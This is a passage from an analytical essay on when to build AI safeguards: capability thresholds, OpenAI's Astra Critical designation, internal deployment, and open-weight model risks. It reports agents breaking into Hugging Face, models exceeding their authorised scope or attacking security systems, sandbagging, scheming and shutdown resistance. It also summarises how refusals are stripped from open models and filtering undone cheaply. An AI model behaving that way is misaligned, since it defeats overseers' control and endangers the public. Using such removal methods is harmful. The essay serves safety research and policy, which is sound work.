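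Finished models can also improve. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then teach it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of the first stage called perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts unseen text. Zvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, by Lee's figures, METR's time horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come after the first stage of training.

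The comparison has weaknesses. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and GPT-5.2 was not made by modifying GPT-4. Still, a developer who had based a threshold on perplexity alone would have missed one of the largest advances of those years. The margin should be wider for a model that others can keep modifying, because they can apply methods that did not exist when the developer tested it. The developer of a hosted model can at least retest it after each change.

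Whoever chooses these numbers may have a stake in the answer. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that when nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can bear, political pressure tends to push catches up. A company with a launch date has a similar motive to plan on a seven-month doubling time and a margin of zero. Writing down d, m and C\* before the test results arrive makes it harder to adjust them afterwards.

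### When early spending pays

Starting at an eighth of the dangerous level means spending money on a danger that may never appear. Economists have studied such decisions since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a paper on environmental preservation and Claude Henry published one on investment under uncertainty. Arrow and Fisher considered a natural area that someone could develop now or later. Because development is permanent, only those who wait can use anything they learn in the meantime about the area's value. The ability to wait therefore has its own value, called option value, even for someone who does not mind risk. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will take irreversible steps too often.

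For AI, the argument supports postponing an irreversible release. It also supports having a control ready, because a developer without one must either abandon the capability or accept the harm when evidence of danger arrives. But money spent on a control can't be recovered either, which is a reason to delay spending it. Whether to build the control early depends on how much it costs and how much would be lost without it.

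Suppose an early control costs 10, in any currency, and would prevent all of a loss of 400. A late control costs 40 because its builders have to hurry and fit it to systems people already use. It would prevent only half the loss. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real.

- **Building early** costs 10 whether or not the danger is real.
- **Waiting** costs nothing if the danger is not real. If it is, the developer pays 40 for the late control and still loses 200, a total of 240. The expected cost is 0.2 × 240, or 48.

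Suppose the early control has probability w of being the wrong design. A wrong design is worthless, so if the danger is real the developer has to build the late control as well and suffers the same loss of 200. The expected cost of building early becomes 10 + 48w, which is less than the 48 expected from waiting as long as w is below 38/48, or about 0.79. A control with a three-in-four chance of being wrong would therefore still be slightly better to build early than late.

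Early spending is worthwhile when the probability that the danger is real, multiplied by the probability that the design is right, exceeds 10/240, or about 4%. If the danger has only a 5% chance of being real, the design needs more than about an 83% chance of being right. A control that interferes with useful work also costs more than its builders' wages. If the total cost is 30 instead of 10, the limit on w falls from 0.79 to about 0.38.

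The case for spending early depends mostly on how badly the late control performs. If the late control also cost 10 and prevented the whole loss, waiting would have an expected cost of only 2, and building early would waste money. Many faults in ordinary software are like this, and it is sensible to fix them as they come up, but waiting is expensive when the harm is hard to reverse.

A developer can often pay for part of a control in advance. Suppose 2 of the 10 covers design, contracts and staff training, and the other 8 covers construction. If tests can show in time whether the danger is real, the developer spends 2 now and 8 only if necessary, for an expected cost of 3.6. The early work also shortens the lead time. If it cuts the remaining building time from nine months to one, the total delay in the example drops from twelve months to four. With a four-month doubling time, construction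 can then wait until the capability reaches half of C\*. This approach depends heavily on the tests, so the developer should allow a larger margin for dangers they fail to detect.

### Controls designed in ignorance

A follower of Collingridge could accept this arithmetic and still dispute the values used. If nobody can foresee how people will use a technology, controls designed in advance will usually be wrong, and w may be well above 0.79. A wrong control can also do harm, because staff who believe they are protected may take larger risks. If that false confidence adds 100 to the loss whenever the danger is real and the design is wrong, the limit on w drops from 0.79 to about 0.56.

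The objection holds for many controls, and Railway's customers would have gained little from a check designed years before agents existed. But w differs greatly from one control to another. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly. Engineers could not calculate every path to an accident, particularly after a design change, but their layers of safety did not depend on predicting which accident would happen. The United States has had one large failure at a commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected radiation deaths at zero.

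Some AI controls have the same property, because they deal with consequences or access whatever the cause. A tested backup helps whether an agent made a mistake, followed an attacker's instructions or pursued a goal of its own. Strong security for model weights is useful whatever dangers the model turns out to pose, as are records of what agents have done, keys that staff can withdraw, and a named person with the authority to stop a system. Clymer and colleagues recommend several controls of this general kind, including telling governments quickly about new dangers and using tools to detect agents that misuse a company's computing power. They also advise developers to strengthen controls step by step as agents take over more of the work, so that they can use experience to correct the design.

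Other controls depend on details that nobody knows early on. A filter for one class of biology question, or a detector for one method of tricking a model, may be obsolete by the time the danger arrives. Many of these controls are quick to build, so developers can wait until the details are clear. They should start with general controls that take a long time to put in place, and weight security is probably the clearest example.

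Controls that need both a long lead time and a detailed forecast, such as a law written for one particular danger, are the hardest to schedule. Developing them in stages is usually the best available option. A government can create the legal power to intervene and train the people who would use it, while leaving the technical details to rules it can change quickly.

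## Capability thresholds as triggers for safeguards

Some AI companies write down in advance which safeguards they will need as their models improve. These promises are the if-then commitments mentioned earlier. The level of ability that triggers one is called a capability threshold, and it corresponds to C\* in the planning rule.

Making such a commitment takes four steps:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems without human help.
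2. It chooses tests for that capability and decides, before it sees any results, which scores would suggest that a model has it.
3. It states which safeguards the capability calls for and how it will check that they work.
4. It states what it will do if they are not ready. It might cancel a release, keep the model away from its own staff or stop training it.

A company that skips the fourth step has committed to little more than running tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares companies' published policies, lists conditions for halting development among the elements they share, along with a timetable for testing and a procedure for changing the policy.

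METR first proposed the general scheme, under the name "responsible scaling policies", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits it for this. OpenAI published its first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, when its models were well short of the abilities it worried about. It wanted to develop the science before anyone needed it.

### What OpenAI promised

The version that still applied when OpenAI's models reached its upper threshold in 2026 was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April of that year. The company tracks a capability closely only if the risk from it meets five criteria:

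- It is plausible, meaning that someone can identify a path from the capability to the harm.
- It is measurable, so tests can follow how close a model is to causing the harm.
- It is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It is new, in that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with older tools.
- It is "instantaneous or irremediable". People either feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

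The last criterion addresses the timing problem by making it a company rule to prepare in advance for harms that OpenAI expects it could do little to repair. But the requirement that a risk be measurable excludes some dangers that may be just as permanent. OpenAI sets no thresholds for these and puts them in a separate group for further research. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A model that sandbags could also hide the abilities that do have thresholds. OpenAI therefore tries to find test methods that overcome sandbagging, or else assumes a cautiously high score.

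Three capabilities meet all five criteria, and each has two thresholds.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
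| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model, and suitable security while developing it. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. It also promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

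Work on a control that takes months to build has to begin before a model reaches the threshold at which the control is needed. OpenAI partly allows for this by committing to start work on safeguards once a system seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It also treats the High threshold for self-improvement as an early milestone, by which it must have made significant progress on the large investments it will need at the Critical threshold.

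OpenAI prepared ahead for its lower threshold, High. It announced extra safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached High in biology. It later said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. The first model it treated as High in cybersecurity followed in February 2026.

One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement can be confirmed only after the fact. A model meets it by letting the company make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. By the time OpenAI could confirm this, it would already have made several generations of progress without the required safeguards. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the arrival of a superhuman research agent. Having safeguards in place in time therefore depends largely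 on whether staff would recognise such an agent promptly.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to the planning rule. Signatories define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. A company can then compare the estimate with the lead time of each safeguard. If the next tier is probably nine months away and the safeguard takes twelve, managers learn of the gap while they can still do something about it.

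### The problem of rivals

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The argument for the change is that a pause protects few people if a rival with a similar model carries on, and may put a less careful company ahead. The objection is that the exception could cover almost every situation in which a pause would matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic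 would rarely have to pause.

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since. Amodei announced in the same essay that the company had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A company can evidently delay training without a written trigger, but outsiders then have no rule for judging whether six weeks was enough or whether the delay should have come sooner.

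OpenAI still promises to halt, but with its own exception. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It has to confirm the facts first, announce the change and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than a test of which developer is ahead, though OpenAI decides whether they are met.

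### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold in August 2026, to a model called Astra. After a few days of internal tests and expert advice, it concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The delay for interpreting results, R in the planning rule, was therefore a few days.

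The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

Whether this fulfilled the 2025 promise is debatable. On a strict reading, the promise required OpenAI to stop all development until it had set out a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and that it specified tougher controls immediately.

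Those controls were not ready everywhere. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused while staff moved them to more secure systems. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. That run restarted on 28 August, three weeks after the first announcement.

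OpenAI formally placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. The model had done something similar with an operating system. By then OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. When tested with prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As a further layer of protection, classifiers looked for misuse, and a separate monitor could stop the model if it seemed to be acting without permission.

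AFP reported that the rollout began two days later. The most advanced cybersecurity functions initially went to a small group of testers. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt other users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The main controls were in place before customers got access to the capability, but some internal controls came after the model already had it. Before the summer, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It extended monitoring to all tool use by Astra on 7 August, when Astra already had the capabilities that tests had just revealed. Work on some of the stricter security was already under way by then because OpenAI's agents had broken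 into Hugging Face in July, not because anyone had forecast when a model would reach Critical.

Pausing made up for part of the missing lead time. While a model is not running, its developer can build controls without exposing anyone to it, though this causes delay. Developers can pause only models they still hold. A pause also can't protect against anything that happened before it, so frequent tests during training matter more than the date of an announcement.

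In the next decision, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, as the company confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had described the earlier Astra as its best-behaved model so far. That model never tried to attack the surrounding security systems in simulated tests that tempted models to do so instead of solving the assigned task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried 56% of the time.

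If the report is right, a test of ability alone would not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because the problem was how the model tended to use its abilities. Good results for one version are therefore weak evidence about the next. A developer needs to repeat behavioural tests for every version, even when it knows the new one is at the same capability level.

### Why internal use needs its own gate

A company can withhold a dangerous model from release and still let its own staff use it for months. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released. Using AI to speed up its own research gives a company an advantage over rivals, and so a reason to keep its best system to itself.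 A safeguard that takes effect at release would never apply to a system that stays internal.

Internal copies may also have fewer restrictions and more access than the public version. In the July break-in, for example, the agents were evidently running without the safeguards that OpenAI had on its public products at the time. OpenAI concluded from later tests that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

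Stix and colleagues are particularly concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model that helps build its successors could influence them before anyone outside the company had used it. They recommend that companies test models for scheming before using them internally and give staff different levels of access according to need. They also want dedicated bodies to oversee internal deployment and companies to agree emergency plans with governments.

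Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds for the same kind of danger. A company reaches the first when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering, meaning that giving up the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe, even though agents do much of that work. They should also be able to detect agents that use large amounts of computing power for unauthorised purposes, and have a plan for restricting or shutting them down. These measures have to withstand sabotage by the agents unless the developer has strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

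The second threshold is the point at which agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year. They would need help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Catastrophic here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before this point, developers should have arrangements for telling their home governments about new dangers rapidly, and security strong enough to stop both well-funded attackers and the AI systems themselves from taking the software. Clymer and colleagues accept that nobody may ever cross this threshold, because self-improvement within these limits may be impossible.

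Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they want developers to start preparing immediately. The thresholds came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants and are not binding on any company. They are also hard to measure directly, because no company will lay off half its engineers as a test. Clymer and colleagues instead suggest watching indirect signs, such as how much code agents write and how useful staff find them.

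The speed-up METR found at Anthropic suggests the company may be close to the first threshold or already past it. Losing a gain of that size might well hurt as much as losing half the engineers. If so, the two years of preparation that most of these measures need should have begun in 2024.

According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, independent evaluators have mostly tested models from the outside before deployment, although much of the danger depends on how developers use and supervise their models internally. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development.

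In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release. It now trains research models without live internet access. This arrangement is much closer to the principle that controls should come first, but OpenAI adopted it weeks after the first Critical model.

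### Ambiguous tests, moving thresholds and self-assessment

Even when a threshold is well designed, someone has to decide whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity refers to flaws of "all severity levels" in "many" well-protected critical systems. The detailed examples it published for Astra concerned a browser and an operating system. Astra also scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor. None of these results directly shows whether Astra meets the "many" criterion, so the designation required judgement.

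OpenAI acted cautiously, as soon as it could not rule out that its model had reached the Critical threshold. That is the right default when acting late would do far more harm than acting early. But a company under more commercial pressure could apply the same wording and wait for proof that its model can attack many systems. A commitment is harder to evade if the developer states beforehand which way it will decide when it is unsure, and which uses of the model it will suspend during further tests.

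Thresholds can also change as models approach them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It did not announce a rewrite until 18 August 2026. By then its models were already approaching or reaching those levels, as Axios noted in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra under the old text. It appears not to have published a new version by the beginning of December, although it had described many of the new practices in blog posts.

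Some revisions improve the rules. OpenAI's changes in August added monitoring and isolation, and a company that refused to update a rule from 2023 would be ignoring three years of evidence. But a developer that can rewrite a rule just before it applies is not really bound by it. One remedy would be to keep the old threshold in force until the new one is public, and to have any weakening take effect only after a fixed delay.

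On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building models beyond each threshold, and the thresholds could move as safeguards improved, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This is a sensible test because a model becomes harder to control when its abilities exceed developers' means of monitoring it.

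The proposed measure is less convincing. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI also did not say who would enforce the limits.

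Self-assessment makes both of the other weaknesses worse, because the company that interprets the tests and revises the thresholds is also harmed by any delay. Kumari observed in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. It can be hard to establish even whether a company's safety team still exists. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

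Companies do sometimes assess themselves honestly even when it is to their disadvantage. OpenAI classified Astra at its most dangerous level and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and neither decision had an obvious commercial benefit. But outsiders mostly learn of cases where a company decided to act. If staff found worrying results and managers explained them away, the public record might look the same as if the tests had gone well.

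On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will examine, among other things, whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitors would notice. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The projects are short, and OpenAI limits whom the assessors may talk to. None of the assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

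Amodei's legislative proposal would go further. It would require assessments before training or internal use, have government agencies or licensed outsiders run tests, and let regulators block a model they considered too dangerous. A company could still set its own thresholds and run its own tests, but it would no longer have the final say on whether its safeguards were ready.

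## Released model weights: what can be done before and after publication

Nobody can recall published weights, so any safeguard that depends on the developer has to work on the day the files go online. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a hosted model with an open-weight one, both from OpenAI. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the hosted model, GPT-4o, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written.

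The table follows an open-weight model from its training data to the user's computer.

| Control point | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer can leave out dangerous material | Closed. Others can add the material through further training |
| Safety training | The developer can teach the model to refuse, and try to make the refusals hard to remove | Closed. Others can retrain the model |
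| Testing | Bad results can stop or delay the release | Weaker. Results can only warn people |
| Decision to publish | The developer can wait or limit access | Closed |
| Hosting sites | A site can reject the upload | Weaker. A site can delete only its own copy |
| Inference providers, which run models for customers | A provider can decide whether to offer the model | Weaker. A provider can refuse customers, who may go elsewhere |
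| The user's own machine | The user has no copy yet | No outsider has control |

"Closed" refers to the published version. The developer can train a safer successor, but anyone who prefers the old model can keep using it.

### Where some control remains

A hosting site has to recognise a model before it can remove it. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. Casper and colleagues say that such sites struggle to find models that break their rules. Researchers have developed statistical tests that show whether two models share an ancestor, which could help a site spot a banned model under a new name. Developers can also hide an identifying mark, called a watermark, in the weights, but it is difficult to make one that is both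 hard to notice and hard to remove.

An inference provider has much of the same control as the developer of a hosted model, because it can see its customers' requests and cut off their access. This matters most for models too large to run on an ordinary computer, since most users have to rent the hardware. A customer refused by one provider can still look for a less careful one in another country.

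Once users run a model on their own machines, the developer is left with only the licence to restrict how they use it. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though its licence prohibited military use. Developers can supply filters with a model, but users can switch them off. Some of the resulting harm is already widespread. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

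### How long refusals last

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested open models after removing their protections. The Irish Times also published the newspaper's report, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times removed the protections from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

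The maker of one removal tool told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the protections from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, but if the last one is right, a developer has almost no time to correct weak refusals after release.

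Google called the removal of protections a known challenge for all open models and said it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said the company withholds models it thinks pose a catastrophic risk, unless it finds sufficient safeguards.

The test showed that the altered models would answer, but not that their answers would help anyone cause harm. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so how dangerous an altered model is depends on what it had already learned. Some researchers therefore try to control what a model learns.

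### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

The usual way to change a released model is fine-tuning, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Many groups have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and they often report that their defences withstood thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attacked these defences, even the best held for only several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly.

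For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a list of key terms to find suspicious documents. In one version, a small language model then checked some of these and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The stricter version, using only the list, removed 8% to 9% of the documents, including many harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of weapons-related biology. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

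The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterwards could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Businesses routinely adapt open models to their own data, so a safeguard that fails this test could disappear without anyone attacking it.

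A filtered model can still answer correctly if a user gives it a scientific paper containing the answer. Circuit breaking covered this gap, so O'Brien and colleagues combined the two methods. The combination was stronger against several attacks, but every defence they tested failed when they fine-tuned the models and also supplied the relevant text. Presumably the fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking, and the text provided the information that had been filtered out.

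Ten thousand steps need not cost much, either. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attackers who already had a suitable dataset could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filtering for less than $100 of computing time. The dataset may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with part of a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and that contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information. Attackers would need specialists to assemble a dataset of the dangerous information itself, unless someone published one. Filtering therefore probably stops many amateurs, but gives much less protection against a well-funded group with its own biologists.

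For some models, attackers can get the filtered-out data for free. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models on data that excluded viral proteins. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others, and the effect was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins, which came from a public database, restored the lost ability and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. This is a serious weakness because developers usually publish the weights of specialised biological models and have mostly relied on filtering to make them safer.

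A preprint from November 2026 goes a step further. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the documents they had removed. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They then counted how much medical text it took to make a model with about a billion parameters as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered model:

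| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The third method comes from Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Suppression during training was about 20 times as durable as filtering alone, up from about three times in the smallest model tested. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text, and every safeguard in the comparison eventually failed.

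These figures can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though they look far worse, because the two experiments used different models, subjects and definitions of success. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this lack of comparability a crisis in the field. It offers a common set of tests, with nine kinds of attack on 21 open models.

Removing only some of the relevant training data may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and saw no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Bengio and colleagues find that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering may be a poor defence against computer break-ins, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

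Filtering has to be ready earlier than the other safeguards. The developer must choose the data filter before the main training run and may discover only at the end that it let too much through. Correcting this can mean retraining the model from scratch, which a company that has just paid for a long run will be reluctant to do.

### Testing what others could make of the model

Since anyone can modify an open model, testing only the version the developer plans to release can be badly misleading. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for tests that cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model.

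Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version of the model itself. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its other abilities. They then trained it further in two fields.

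For biology, the researchers taught gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned and trained it on public and internal datasets. In early experiments, the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to identify them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver finds hidden text by exploiting a planted weakness. The model could use security software and a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites containing the solutions.

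OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had placed below its High threshold in both fields. The modified gpt-oss improved substantially in biology. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others, and it matched o3 on average in outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio. It was still far worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

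The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, where every version scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, rather than from gaps in security knowledge. Repeated attempts would have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would take 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many tries might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but an intruder in a live system would risk being noticed.

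OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model had not reached High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss.

The study is the right kind of test, but its result is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and basic tools. They also did not retrain the model on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. A determined group would have years to try larger training sets, better tools and retraining on the filtered text.

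They also argued that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, since another open model scored about as well on most biology tests. They had not given the rival models the same extra training, so those models were probably stronger than they appeared, which supports OpenAI's argument in this case. But the argument is risky as a general rule. If each developer compares its model only with the previous release, a series of small improvements can take open models past a dangerous threshold without any single release seeming to matter. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and want developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

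Few other developers seem to have run this kind of fine-tuning test before release. Casper and colleagues, whose evidence comes mostly from 2025, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported one.

Even a thorough test covers only the methods known at the time. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who raised a model well above its advertised ability with a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning. Some older open models have acquired reasoning skills this way. One of the uncensored models that Wallace and colleagues cite began as Meta's Llama. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained it to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and someone else then removed the refusals. Meta could hardly have tested for this, because R1 did not exist when Meta published the weights.

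Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted gains from their own fine-tuning, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in the same way. A model released without such training has more room for improvement, so its developer should allow a larger safety margin. The margin has to last until better models are freely available, after which an attacker gains little by improving the old one.

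### Theft as involuntary release

Someone who steals a model's weights has the same freedom as someone who downloads them, and the developer has even less control. A company can choose and test the version it publishes, but a thief takes whatever is on the servers, which may include versions more dangerous than any the company would release. For its tests, for example, OpenAI had to create the modified versions of gpt-oss, whose weights it has kept private, and a version of o3 trained not to refuse.

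Someone who stole a hosted model's weights would not get many of its safeguards, such as the filters, the monitoring and the staff who close suspicious accounts. A developer that expects to keep a model on its own servers has less reason to filter the training data or make the refusals durable, so a stolen hosted model could be easier to misuse than one prepared for release. The developer could at least run a worst-case fine-tuning test to learn how much a thief could gain.

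Security has to be in place before training begins, because developers save copies of the weights during training, and a late copy may be almost as useful as the finished model. Wallace and colleagues ran all their evaluations on a near-final copy of gpt-oss because its capabilities were already similar to the final model's. A company that waits until the product launch to strengthen security therefore leaves the weights exposed for much of their existence, and it cannot make them stop working if they are stolen. Since the strongest protection takes years to build, the company has to start long before the training run, or postpone the run as Anthropic did in November 2026.

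Fewer people can misuse a stolen model than a published one if the thief keeps it secret. But those people are likely to be skilled and well funded, and the developer may not notice the theft, in which case nobody warns potential victims.

### What openness offers in return

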